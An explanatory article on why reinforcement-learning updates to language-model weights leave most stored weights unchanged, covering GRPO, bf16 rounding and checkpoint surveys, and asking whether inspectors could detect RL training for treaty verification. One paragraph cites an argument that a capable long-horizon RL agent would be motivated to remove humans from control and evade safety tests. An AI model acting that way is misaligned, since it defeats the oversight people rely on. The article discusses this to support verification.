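# Sparsity and low rank of reinforcement-learning weight updates in language models

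## Background: post-training, checkpoints and the inspector's question

A large language model is a program that predicts text, and its behaviour depends on billions of stored numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training the model, first in a long stage on general text and then in several shorter stages called post-training. Reinforcement learning (RL), which adjusts the weights according to a reward given to answers, is now a standard part of post-training. In 2025 researchers compared the weights of models before and after RL. RL seemed to change only a small share of the weights, to change many of the same ones in separate runs, and to avoid the strongest directions in the weights. Training by imitation seemed to do the opposite. If that contrast holds, someone with copies of a model's weights might be able to tell whether RL took place without relying on the developer's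 account. Researchers still dispute how much of the contrast comes from RL itself.

### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer runs the network over a very large body of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. A training step then computes the gradient, which is a list of how quickly the probability of the actual next token would change as each weight changes. The step moves each weight a little in the direction that makes that token more probable, and a setting called the learning rate controls how far. After many steps, the result is a base model, which continues text fluently but has not been trained specifically to answer questions.

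Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the same kind of step to different text. The developer supplies questions paired with answers, and the steps raise the probability of those answers. In RL, the model usually generates the answers itself, and a reward determines which of them become more probable.

The DeepSeekMath models went through the whole sequence. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, took a 7-billion-weight model already trained on code and trained it on 500 billion more tokens, more than half of them from mathematical web pages. They then applied SFT on worked solutions. Finally, they applied RL on about 144,000 questions from the SFT data, and the score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 46.8% to 51.7%. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, describe this order as conventional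 but not universal. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the developer skipped SFT and applied RL directly to a base model.

### One maths problem, two training steps

To train a model with SFT on the question "If three pens cost £2, how much do twelve cost?", somebody has to provide a solution, such as "twelve pens make four groups of three, and four times two is 8". The training step raises the probability of each token in that solution, given the question and the tokens before it, without the model generating an answer of its own.

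RL on the same problem can proceed by Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that Shao and colleagues introduced. The model first writes a group of answers to the one question. Suppose there are four, ending in 8, 24, 18 and 6. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0 and their average is 0.25. GRPO scores each answer against its group. For answer $i$ in a group of $G$, with reward $r_i$, the score (called the advantage) is

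$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The standard deviation here is about 0.43, so the correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong answer gets about −0.58. Some variants, such as the one in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), skip the division and use the reward minus the group average, which here would be 0.75 and −0.25. Either way, every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage, and the training step makes the correct answer's tokens more probable and the wrong answers' tokens less probable.

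Scoring the answers requires only knowing that the result is 8, so nobody had to write a solution, but an answer that reaches 8 by bad reasoning also gets full credit. If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every reward equals the average and the problem contributes nothing to that step. Larger groups make this less likely; Shao and colleagues sampled 64 answers per question.

Their rewards came from a second trained model that scored the answers. When the reward comes instead from an automatic check, such as whether the final answer is correct or a program passes its tests, the method is called RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) use verifiable rewards with GRPO, which they call the dominant algorithm for training reasoning models.

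GRPO also has two brakes. For each token it computes the ratio $\rho$ between the token's probability under the current weights and its probability under the weights that wrote the answer, and then maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, this term stops raising the probability of a token in a correct answer once that probability has risen by 20% since sampling. The other limit is a penalty on how far the model's probabilities move from those of a frozen earlier copy, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Many recent versions, including Miahi and Belilovsky's, omit this penalty.

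Written as gradients, the two kinds of training look rather similar. For a question $x$, let $\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ be the probability the model gives to token $t$ of a text $y$, given the question and the earlier tokens. SFT moves the weights along

$$\sum_t \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y$ is the supplied solution. Shao and colleagues made only one update after each round of sampling, so $\rho$ equals 1 when the step begins and the clipping does nothing. Leaving the KL penalty aside, GRPO then moves the weights along the same sum, computed for each sampled answer, divided by the answer's length, multiplied by its advantage and averaged over the group. It amounts to imitation of the model's own text, with some answers counting negatively.

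Both methods end by adding small positive or negative amounts to the same weights, with no label to show which method was used. Anyone hoping to recognise RL in the weights therefore has to look for traces of something that differs in practice: the source of the text, the sign and size of the advantages, or settings such as the learning rate.

### On-policy data, preferences and distillation

RL researchers call the model being trained the policy. Text is on-policy if the current policy generated it and off-policy otherwise. The four sampled answers about pens are on-policy, while the supplied solution is off-policy. The distinction is less clear in large systems, where separate machines generate answers while the weights keep changing. Miahi and Belilovsky measure this lag as off-policy delay, the number of training steps between the weights that generated an answer and the weights being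 updated on it. Mukherjee and colleagues use the broader term "in-distribution" for any text close to what the current model would generate, which can include stored answers if the developer has already run SFT on them.

Preference optimisation is hard to classify as either imitation or RL. It trains on pairs of better and worse answers, or on single answers labelled good or bad. The best-known method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, measured against a frozen earlier copy of the model. KTO and SimPO are related methods. The answers often come from a stored collection, and training need not involve any sampling. DPO also has no separate reward model. Mukherjee and colleagues nonetheless count it as RL, and Shao and colleagues class it among "direct or simplified RL techniques".

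Of the ten RL-trained models that Mukherjee and colleagues compared with their predecessors, six were trained with off-policy preference methods and only four with on-policy RL on sampled answers. A finding about "RL" in that collection is therefore largely a finding about preference optimisation. Shao and colleagues extend their classification to rejection sampling, where the model writes many answers and the developer discards the wrong ones, then trains the model on the rest with SFT. In the pens example, the model would imitate the answer that ended in 8 and ignore the other three. A developer could correctly call this training step imitation, even though the text was selected by a check on correctness.

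Distillation trains one model, the student, using another, the teacher. In its simplest form, the student is trained by SFT on answers the teacher generates. If the teacher was trained with RL, the student may pick up much of the resulting skill without any RL of its own. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the text and the teacher supplies the training signal, typically the probabilities it would have given to each token. The data are as on-policy as in GRPO but there is no reward, so this method is a useful test of whether a pattern in the weights comes from rewards or from training on self-generated text.

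### Checkpoints and weight updates

A checkpoint is a saved copy of all of a model's weights at one moment in training. The weight update is a later checkpoint minus an earlier one, called the reference checkpoint. If a weight was 0.5000 before RL and 0.5002 afterwards, its update is 0.0002. The update is only the net change, so a weight that rose and then returned to its starting value has an update of zero. If the two checkpoints span both SFT and RL, the update is the sum of the changes from both stages.

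Most weights sit in matrices, rectangular tables of numbers. A weight matrix $W$ turns one list of numbers into another, and the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ sets how strongly input $j$ feeds output $i$. The update to one matrix is $\Delta W = W_{\text{after}} - W_{\text{before}}$. One can examine it entry by entry, or ask what it does to the matrix as a whole. For the second purpose researchers use the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes a matrix as a sum of simple pieces. Each piece takes one direction among the inputs to one direction among the outputs, with a strength called its singular value. A matrix of four entries is enough to see it:

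$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = 3 \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + 1 \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The singular values are 3 and 1. The input (1, 1) comes out as (3, 3), three times as long, while (1, −1) comes out unchanged. The directions that a matrix stretches most are its principal directions, here the one along (1, 1). Matrices in a real model have thousands of rows and columns, and they usually stretch a few directions much more than the rest.

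If training adds 0.1 to all four entries, the larger singular value rises from 3 to 3.2 and the smaller one stays at 1. If training instead adds 0.1 to the two diagonal entries and subtracts 0.1 from the other two, the larger value stays at 3 and the smaller one rises to 1.2. Both updates change every entry by 0.1 in magnitude, so a count of changed weights cannot distinguish them, even though only the first strengthens the principal direction.

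### The inspector's question

Suppose a developer declares that it trained a model only by imitation, using pretraining and SFT but no RL. An inspector who has the model's checkpoints wants to check this. Can the weight updates provide evidence?

RL is a main way of training models to act as autonomous agents, which carry out long tasks through many steps with little supervision. *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (2026), for example, uses GRPO as its training framework. Some researchers regard such systems as especially dangerous. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that a capable RL agent that plans far ahead would have a strong incentive to remove humans from control if they might withhold its reward, and that safety tests would probably miss this. They propose barring developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning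 agents, whether or not the agents are trained with RL. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), would restrict larger training runs to an approved list of techniques. Its definition of the methods in question names RL algorithms, though it does not ban RL as such. Inspectors would check the training code against the list before a run began, and the developer would have to hand over checkpoints on request.

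Proposals for verifying claims about training rely mostly on evidence other than the weights. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how one party could check that another produced its declared models as claimed, for example by re-running parts of the declared training on trusted machines. It also explains why testing a model's behaviour may not be enough. A model might be open to misuse because somebody trained its safeguards away or because they never worked well, and only its training history can show which. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 mechanisms, including whistleblowers, reviews of training code and data, and tests for unexplained gains in ability, but does not list inferring the training method from the weights.

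Such an inference could be useful when records are incomplete. Under the draft treaty, training runs below $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations need no report or approval, and an RL run can be much smaller. One pass through the 144,000 DeepSeekMath questions, with 64 answers each of up to 1,024 tokens, would produce at most about 9.4 billion tokens. If generation, scoring and training together take a dozen operations per weight per token, a 7-billion-weight model would need roughly $8 \times 10^{20}$ operations, less than a tenth of the threshold. Nobody would have reviewed the code for such a run, but the next checkpoint would include its changes to the weights.

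The inspector would first have to establish what a declaration of "imitation only" means. It is literally true of a student trained on the transcripts of an RL-trained teacher, and arguably true of a model trained with rejection sampling. Whether it is true of a model trained with DPO depends on whose definition applies. The inspector would also need a reference checkpoint from before the suspected RL, which only the developer may be able to supply.

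Three reported traits of weight updates might serve as evidence. Update sparsity is the share of weights that count as unchanged between two checkpoints. Overlap is the extent to which separate training runs change the same weights, measured by comparing their update masks. An update mask is a map of which weights changed. An update is off-principal if it falls mostly outside the principal directions of the weight matrix before the update, or outside the individual weights that those directions make largest.

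## Update sparsity: how it is measured and what was found

Update sparsity is the easiest of the three traits to compute. Anyone with two checkpoints can count the weights that differ between them, without the training data or code. The count depends on what qualifies as a difference, and the two main surveys of released models used different rules.

### The definition

Mukherjee and colleagues write $\theta^0$ and $\theta^1$ for the lists of all $n$ weights before and after training. Their definition of update sparsity is

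$$\text{sparsity}(\theta^0,\theta^1) = 1 - \frac{\lVert \theta^1-\theta^0 \rVert_0}{n}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_0$ counts the entries that are not zero. If 150 weights out of 1,000 changed, the sparsity is 85%, so high sparsity means few changes. In practice they treat two values as equal when they differ by no more than 0.00001. They took this tolerance from PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks, where it is a default for checking gradients. All of their models use bfloat16 (bf16), a 16-bit number format that keeps only two to three significant decimal digits, and the tolerance was meant to allow for that coarseness.

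A sparse update leaves most of a model's weights unchanged, whereas in a sparse model most weights are zero. The unchanged weights are usually not zero, so a sparse update does not make the model sparse. For example, if four weights of 0.31, −0.07, 0.52 and 0.18 become 0.31, −0.07, 0.53 and 0.18, the update is 75% sparse, but none of the weights are zero.

### The first survey of released checkpoints

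Mukherjee and colleagues compared ten models from Hugging Face with their predecessors. The models' developers had left every weight free to change and had used no technique that encourages sparsity, yet between 68.5% and 96.0% of each model's weights stayed the same through RL or preference optimisation. The lowest figure was for the GRPO stage of DeepSeekMath and the highest was for Eurus-7b, which was trained with KTO. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86.0% of the weights were unchanged after more than 8,000 steps of RL. Larger models tended to have sparser updates than smaller ones from the same family. After DPO, for example, 81.4% of the weights were unchanged in the 8-billion-weight version of Tulu 3, compared with 95.2% in the 70-billion-weight version.

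SFT, by contrast, left only 6% to 15% of weights unchanged. Each of the three SFT stages came immediately before an RL or preference stage in the survey, so the contrast appears within each model's training history. However, the stages also differed in step size. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) reports learning rates between 0.000002 and 0.00002 for the SFT stages, and rates of 0.000001 and 0.0000005 for two of the on-policy RL stages. For Eurus-2, the SFT rate was forty times the RL rate.

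The lower bound of 68.5% holds only for the ten models in the main comparison. An appendix to the same paper reports 53.2% for mistral-orpo-alpha, which was trained with a preference method called ORPO. For a model trained with SimPO, the appendix gives 76.4%, while the main results give 86.5%. Both appendix figures are still far from the SFT range, but 68.5% is not a safe floor for an inspector choosing a cut-off.

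The unchanged weights are spread throughout the network. A language model is a stack of similar layers, each with several weight matrices. Mukherjee and colleagues examined one model trained with DPO and one with PRIME, an on-policy RL method in which a separate reward model also scores the steps within an answer. Nearly every layer and matrix had a similar share of unchanged weights. The exception was layer normalisation, a small set of weights that rescale the numbers passing through the network, which hardly changed.

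Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, drew similar profiles of several 7-billion-weight models, for SFT as well as RL. Normalisation weights almost never changed under either method, so their lack of change doesn't distinguish RL from SFT. SFT substantially changed the output head, the final matrix that produces a score for each possible next token, while RL changed it little. Little change in the output head might therefore be a more specific sign of RL than the overall count of changed weights, although the evidence comes from only a handful of models.

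### How sparsity changes during a run

Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of stored weights did not change in a single training step, in models from three families with between 0.5 and 7 billion weights. Over 400 steps, this share had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points and never fell below 98%. More than 98% of weights were still identical between checkpoints up to eight steps apart.

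Mukherjee and colleagues compared 21 checkpoints from one PRIME run with the starting model. Sparsity fell as training went on, then began to level off at around 80%. On average, about 7% of the weights differed between one checkpoint and the next. About 72% of the weights never changed, another 20% had different values at the end, and the remaining 8% had changed and then returned to their starting values. If each of the twenty intervals had changed a fresh random 7%, fewer than a quarter of the weights would have stayed unchanged, so training kept changing the same minority of weights.

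It is less clear whether sparsity levels off in general. Mukherjee and colleagues infer that training length matters mostly early on, because DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for over twenty times as many steps as the PRIME run and still left 86.0% of its weights unchanged. They acknowledge that all of the models might be severely undertrained, but think this unlikely. The comparison is weak evidence either way, because DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a much larger model with a different starting point, and larger models tended to have sparser updates anyway. Wu and colleagues followed two smaller models, with 1 and 4 billion weights, through training with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older RL algorithm on which GRPO builds. Sparsity declined gradually in both, while accuracy went up and down.

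Interpreting a sparsity figure requires knowing how much training separates the two checkpoints being compared. A sparsity of 99% is ordinary for one step of RL but would be surprising for a whole run.

### Retraining only the changed weights

Mukherjee and colleagues also tested whether training only the weights that RL changes gives the same result as training all of them. They first ran RL normally and recorded which weights had changed by the end. They then repeated the run from the same starting checkpoint, with the same data, settings and number of steps, but set the gradient to zero for every weight that had not changed in the first run.

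One retraining used DPO and the other used PRIME. With DPO, 94.0% of the retrained model's weights matched those from the full run to within 0.00001, and with PRIME, 90.5% did. At a tolerance of 0.0001, all the weights matched in both cases. The retrained models also performed at least as well as those from the full runs. The retrained DPO model averaged 41.9% on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests, against 40.3% for the full run. The retrained PRIME model scored 72.2% on MATH500, a selection of the MATH problems, against 69.8% for the full run.

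The 94.0% match is less impressive than it sounds, because most of it is automatic. Weights outside the mask had barely moved in the full run, and the second run froze them, so only weights inside the mask could disagree. If the DPO run was about as sparse as the released Tulu 3 model, at 81.4%, then 81.4 of the 94.0 percentage points were guaranteed, and the other 12.6 came from the 18.6% of weights that were free to move. About two thirds of those free weights ended up within the tolerance. The same calculation for PRIME, using the released model's sparsity of 77.0%, gives a little under three fifths of the free weights.

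The perfect match at a tolerance of 0.0001 is also hard to interpret. RL changes many weights by less than that, and even the starting model might match the trained one on most weights at this tolerance. Mukherjee and colleagues tabulate sparsity only for tolerances up to 0.00001, so the size of this effect is unknown.

The experiment shows that RL could reach the same performance, and roughly the same weights, without changing the weights outside the mask. It does not show that only the weights inside the mask would have worked. In *Random Sparse Subnetworks Suffice for RLVR*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov picked 1% of the weights at random and trained only those. Across three models and two kinds of task, the results matched or exceeded those of training every weight. The mask therefore marks where an unrestricted run happened to make visible changes, and a different set of weights could have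 supported the same improvement. Mukherjee and colleagues ran the retraining experiment only with DPO and PRIME, so it does not help to separate RL from SFT.

### Why a fixed tolerance misleads

Because bf16 keeps a fixed number of significant digits, the gaps between neighbouring values are wide for large numbers and narrow for small ones. Near 0.1, the gap is about 0.0005, so any stored change to a weight of that size is far larger than the tolerance of 0.00001, and the tolerance makes no difference. Near 0.001, the gap is about 0.0000076, so a weight can move to the next available value and the comparison will count it as unchanged. Near 0.0001, the gap is about 0.0000005, so a weight can move by twenty gaps, or nearly 10% of its value, and still count as unchanged.

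The tolerance therefore hides changes only in weights smaller than about 0.002. Its effect depends on how many such weights a model has and how far they moved. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme case in which a weight doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002, crossing about 134 gaps between adjacent bf16 values, but counts as unchanged. The paper also warns of the opposite error, since 1024.001 and 1024.002 differ by more than the tolerance but bf16 stores both as 1024. This error cannot occur when both checkpoints are already in bf16, because both values would already be rounded to 1024. For such checkpoints, a fixed tolerance can only make an update look sparser than it is.

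Mukherjee and colleagues' appendix gives an idea of how large the effect can be. They recomputed sparsity with a tolerance of 0.00000001, which nearly requires an exact match.

| Model after training | Method | Unchanged at 0.00001 | Unchanged at 0.00000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7b-kto | KTO | 96.0% | 71.8% |
| Tulu-3-70B-DPO | DPO | 95.2% | 87.6% |
| Tulu-3-8B-DPO | DPO | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| math-shepherd-mistral-7b-rl | PPO | 80.8% | 52.5% |
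| Eurus-2-7B-PRIME | PRIME | 77.0% | 75.3% |
| mistral-orpo-beta | ORPO | 76.9% | 73.2% |
| deepseek-math-7b-rl | GRPO | 68.5% | 68.1% |

A stricter tolerance hardly changes the measured sparsity for DeepSeekMath, but it lowers the PPO model's by 28 percentage points, from well above DeepSeekMath's to well below it. Eurus-7b-kto, which looked sparsest at the 0.00001 tolerance, drops below four of the other models in the table. Differences between individual RL models at 0.00001 therefore partly reflect how many small weights each model has and how little those weights moved. The gap between RL and SFT remains, since a stricter tolerance can only lower the 6% to 15% sparsity reported for SFT.

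### The relative test and the second survey

Zhu and colleagues replaced the fixed tolerance with one that scales with the weight. They count a weight as unchanged if its values before and after, $w$ and $\hat w$, satisfy

$$|\hat w - w| \le \eta \,\max(|w|, |\hat w|), \qquad \eta = 0.001$$

The test counts two weights as equal if they differ by at most 0.1% of the larger value. Two different bf16 numbers always differ by more than about 0.39%, so only identical numbers pass. Comparing the stored bits of two bf16 checkpoints would therefore amount to the same test.

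They applied it to 15 pairs of checkpoints, most newer than those in the first survey. Twelve pairs were taken before and after RL with verifiable rewards, and three before and after SFT.

| Starting model | Training | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | SFT, maths and code | 0.6% |
| Qwen-1.5B | SFT, mixed data | 2.8% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | SFT, maths | 18.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | RL, five separate runs | 36.3% to 53.8% |
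| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | RL, maths | 61.7% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | RL, maths | 68.3% |
| Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | RL, maths and code | 69.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | RL, maths | 79.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | RL, maths, two separate runs | 79.7% and 79.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | RL, maths | 91.7% |

The two Qwen3-14B-Base rows are the most informative. Both runs started from the same weights, used maths data, and produced models that performed about equally well on maths. SFT left 18.8% of the weights unchanged, while RL left 68.3%. The starting model and the amount of maths learned cannot explain this gap, but differences in training settings might.

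The five runs from the 1.5-billion-weight DeepSeek model give some evidence about the effect of training length. Three of them, trained on maths or code alone, left between 45.5% and 53.8% of the weights unchanged. The other two left 38.4% and 36.3% unchanged, and came from ProRL, a project that continued RL for more than 3,000 steps on a mixture of subjects. The mixture may account for some of the drop, but these figures fit the gradual decline that Wu and colleagues saw better than a general floor near 80%.

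The two tests can give substantially different results for the same pair of models. Wu and colleagues used the 0.00001 tolerance on two pairs that Zhu and colleagues had measured with the relative test. For DeepScaleR, a maths model, 77.4% of weights were unchanged under the tolerance and 53.8% under the relative test. For DeepCoder, a coding model, the figures were 70.3% and 45.5%. A threshold taken from one survey would therefore be wrong by more than 20 points if an inspector applied it with the other survey's test.

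In each survey, every RL stage had a sparser update than every SFT stage, but Wu and colleagues found an SFT update that comes close. The SFT that produced MiniMath from the same 1.5-billion-weight DeepSeek model left 60.4% of the weights unchanged at the 0.00001 tolerance, compared with 70.3% to 77.4% for the four RL models from that starting point. But a 7-billion-weight model trained with an RL algorithm called GPG had only 46.5% of its weights unchanged. Wu and colleagues also note that some RL-trained agent models in earlier work had fairly dense updates, like those of SFT. On these figures, a sparse update makes it more likely that a developer used RL but does not rule out SFT, and a dense update does not rule out RL.

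Some of the variation among RL runs comes from choices unrelated to the reward, such as the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. In *Do We Need Adam?* (2026), RL on Qwen3-8B left about 90% of the weights unchanged with AdamW, the usual optimiser, and 99.99% with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), again using the 0.00001 tolerance.

In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained the same starting model separately with RL and SFT, and measured the size of the weight changes as well as their number. They used LoRA, which keeps the original matrices fixed and trains small additional ones whose product is added to them. About 20% of the weights changed by more than 0.00001 under RL, compared with 93% under SFT. The length of the whole update, treated as a single vector, was about 0.03 for RL and 7.4 for SFT. LoRA generally gives every weight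 in an affected matrix at least a tiny change, so the 20% figure counts only changes above the threshold and does not mean that the other 80% of weights stayed exactly the same.

The same ambiguity affects the disagreement over what sparsity is. Mukherjee and colleagues call it "intrinsic", both in the first version of their paper and in the abstract published at NeurIPS in 2025, meaning that it appears without any technique designed to produce it. *The Path Not Taken* calls it a "superficial artifact" of a deeper tendency in where RL makes changes, which the limited precision of bf16 exaggerates. Both descriptions are compatible with the counts in the two surveys, because those counts concern the weights as stored in bf16. Training systems commonly keep a second, more precise copy of the weights. In *SparseRL-Sync* (2026), which examined RL on a model with 30 billion weights, each update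 changed fewer than 1% of the bf16 weights but more than 99% of the weights in the 32-bit copy.

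## How rounding and step size hide small changes

The difference between the bf16 weights and the 32-bit copy comes from rounding. RL usually takes very small steps, and neighbouring bf16 numbers are often much further apart than one step. A weight can therefore change in the 32-bit copy while its bf16 value stays the same. How often this happens depends on the sizes of the weight and the steps, and on whether successive steps go in the same direction.

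### The bf16 format

A bf16 number has one bit for its sign, eight for its exponent and seven for its fraction. The exponent selects a range between two consecutive powers of two, such as 1 to 2, or 1/64 to 1/32. The fraction selects one of 128 evenly spaced positions within that range. For a weight $w$ with $2^e \le |w| < 2^{e+1}$, the spacing between positions is

$$u = 2^{e-7}$$

Each range is twice as wide as the one below it but has the same number of positions, so the spacing doubles from one range to the next. It is about 0.0078 between 1 and 2, and 0.0625 between 8 and 16. The spacing is always between 1/256 and 1/128 of the weight.

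The computer normally rounds a result that falls between two representable values to the nearer one. A weight that starts at one of these values therefore returns to it unless the change is larger than $u/2$, half the gap between neighboring values. This threshold is between 1/512 and 1/256 of the weight. Miahi and Belilovsky call the loss of smaller changes "update absorption".

### One weight, followed through training

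The size of a typical step depends on the optimiser. Adam, on which AdamW is a slight variation, keeps two running averages for every weight: one of recent gradients, $m$, and one of their squares, $v$. Apart from a correction that matters mostly early in training, the step is

$$\Delta w = -\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by $\sqrt{v}$ cancels out the size of the gradient. If a weight's gradient is the same at every step, the weight moves by about $\eta$ each time, whether the gradient is large or small. If the gradient keeps changing sign, $m$ shrinks and so does the step. Miahi and Belilovsky prove that a step cannot exceed $10\eta$ with the default settings, or about $1.41\eta$ with the settings common in language-model training. The learning rate is therefore a reasonable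 guide to how far a weight moves in one step.

A weight of 0.02 lies between 1/64 and 1/32, where bf16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart. The nearest one is 0.02002, and its neighbours are 0.01990 and 0.02014. The stored weight has to rise by more than 0.000061, half the spacing, to round up to 0.02014. At the learning rate of 0.000003 that Miahi and Belilovsky used in their main experiments, a typical step is about a twentieth of that distance.

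If the training software keeps the weight only in bf16, the first step takes it from 0.02002 to 0.020023, and rounding returns it to 0.02002. The next step starts from the same value and has the same result, so a million such steps would leave the weight unchanged. Even a step of $10\eta$, or 0.00003, would be too small to change it.

A 32-bit master copy of the weights avoids this. The optimiser adds its steps to the master copy, and the software rounds the result to bf16 for generating text. Near 0.02, 32-bit numbers are only about 0.000000002 apart, so small steps add up. After 20 upward steps, the master copy has risen by 0.00006, but the bf16 value is still 0.02002. The 21st step crosses the halfway point, and the bf16 value jumps to 0.02014. The next jump takes about 41 more steps because the master copy has to cross a full gap instead of half of one.

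Near a weight of 0.0005, however, the spacing is about 0.000004, so a single step of 0.000003 is enough to change the stored value. The threshold is roughly $256\eta$, or 0.00077 at this learning rate. In the five models Miahi and Belilovsky measured, between 94.8% and 97.6% of the weights were above this threshold, and the median weight was 13 to 23 times larger than it. Most weights in a language model are therefore too large for one ordinary RL step to change their stored values.

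### Non-zero gradients and unchanged weights

The per-step figures are consistent with this account. On average, one step left 98.9% to 99.4% of the weights unchanged in the five models, even though about 99% of the gradients were non-zero for every model and learning rate. The optimiser therefore computed an update for nearly every weight, but rounding removed most of these updates. The five models were trained with bf16 weights alone. When Miahi and Belilovsky trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with a 32-bit master copy and rounded it to bf16 after each step, more than 99.4% of the weights still did not change per step.

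If rounding is responsible, larger steps should change more weights. Miahi and Belilovsky varied the learning rate from 0.0000005 to 0.000005 and found that sparsity fell steadily as the rate rose, but even at the highest rate, more than 97% of weights were unchanged over 32 steps. They could not raise the rate much further because RL became unstable above about 0.000005.

Miahi and Belilovsky raised the learning rate from zero to its full value over the first 20 steps of training. Sparsity began near 100%, fell to about 98% around step 20, and recovered to between 99% and 99.5% over the next 20 to 30 steps. The fall is consistent with rounding, but the learning rate was constant during the recovery, so something else must also affect sparsity. They attribute the recovery to Adam, in which $m$ responds faster than $v$ while gradients are growing, making steps temporarily larger than usual.

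*bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (Gao and Gao, 2026) tests this more quantitatively. For Qwen3-1.7B at a learning rate of 0.000001, the paper calculates from the sizes of the weights and of Adam's steps that 0.3% to 0.7% of the bf16 weights should change per step, and it reports a measured 0.4% to 0.5%. This is good evidence that rounding and step size explain how many weights change in one step. However, the calculation takes the distribution of Adam's steps from the run itself and does not explain why the steps have those sizes.

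Changes hidden by rounding can have large effects. Gao and Gao took one optimiser step on 64 logic puzzles about which characters are lying. Accuracy rose from 17% to 84% when the model ran on the 32-bit weights, but stayed at 19% through three steps when it ran on the rounded (bf16) copy. Over longer runs, the rounded model lagged 50 to 150 steps behind the optimiser. In some runs, however, the 32-bit model ended 12 to 50 points below the rounded one, because the training data had come from the rounded model throughout.

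Rounding has the same effect in other kinds of training. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (Chen, Villar and Hayou, 2026) studies SFT, DPO and RL with verifiable rewards, both with a 32-bit master copy and with bf16 weights alone. In its analysis of bf16-only training, halving a small learning rate halves the intended steps and roughly halves the share of weights that change. The expected improvement per step therefore falls to about a quarter of its previous value, compared with a half when there is a master copy.

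Rounding changes how much the best learning rate falls when a developer trains more of a model's layers. If the number of trained layers rises from 1 to 16, the best rate should fall about 16-fold with a high-precision master copy of the weights but only 4-fold without one. Experiments by Chen and colleagues roughly matched these predictions. They measured the rounding effect itself in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so a sufficiently small learning rate should make SFT updates sparse too.

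### From one step to a whole run

Miahi and Belilovsky found that fewer than 3% of the weights differed after 32 steps. If each step had changed a new random 1% of the weights, about 28% would have differed. Most of the changes must therefore have fallen on the same few weights or cancelled out. Rounding explains this well because the smallest weights can change at almost every step while the larger ones stay the same.

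With a master copy, larger weights also change eventually. Gao and Gao estimate that a weight drifting steadily in one direction crosses a rounding boundary every 50 to 200 steps at a learning rate of 0.000001, so many weights can cross one in a run of several hundred steps. This is why about 99% of weights can stay the same in each step even though the released models in the two surveys had much lower sparsity over whole runs.

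How the weights are stored also affects how sparsity changes over a long run. If they are stored only in bf16, many of the larger weights can never change at a given learning rate, so sparsity should level off. Sparsity can keep falling with a master copy as long as the learning rate stays high enough. If the developer gradually reduces the learning rate towards zero, as many do, the bf16 weights eventually stop changing even though the master copy is still changing.

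The direction of the steps matters as well as their size. At a learning rate of 0.000001, a weight of 0.02 needs about 61 steps in the same direction to change its bf16 value. If each step went up or down at random, the weight would typically need roughly 3,700 steps, because its typical distance from the start would grow with the square root of the number of steps.

*Do We Need Adam?* compares the gradient at step 50 with Adam's running average of earlier gradients, in an RL run and an SFT run on the same 1.7-billion-weight model. Both runs used code tasks and a learning rate of 0.000001. The cosine similarity between the gradient and the average was 0.997 for SFT and −0.007 for RL, where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they have no alignment. This suggests that successive steps cancel more in RL than in SFT, which would leave more weights unchanged even at the same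 learning rate. However, the comparison covers only one moment in one pair of runs, and it could miss a weak, steady drift that adds up over thousands of steps.

### Training in 32-bit precision

The most direct way to test the role of rounding is to train without bf16. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) considered whether RL makes models forget less of what they already know than SFT does because it changes fewer weights. They traced the sparse updates to bf16 training. When they repeated the training entirely in 32-bit precision, the sparsity disappeared and performance was the same.

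RL can therefore work without leaving most weights exactly unchanged. The result is weaker evidence about how the changes are distributed. A typical step of 0.000003 spans about 1,600 gaps between 32-bit numbers near 0.02, and a step a thousand times smaller would still change the stored value. An exact 32-bit comparison counts a barely altered weight the same as one that has moved far. Most of the change could still be concentrated in a small part of the model, with tiny movements everywhere else.

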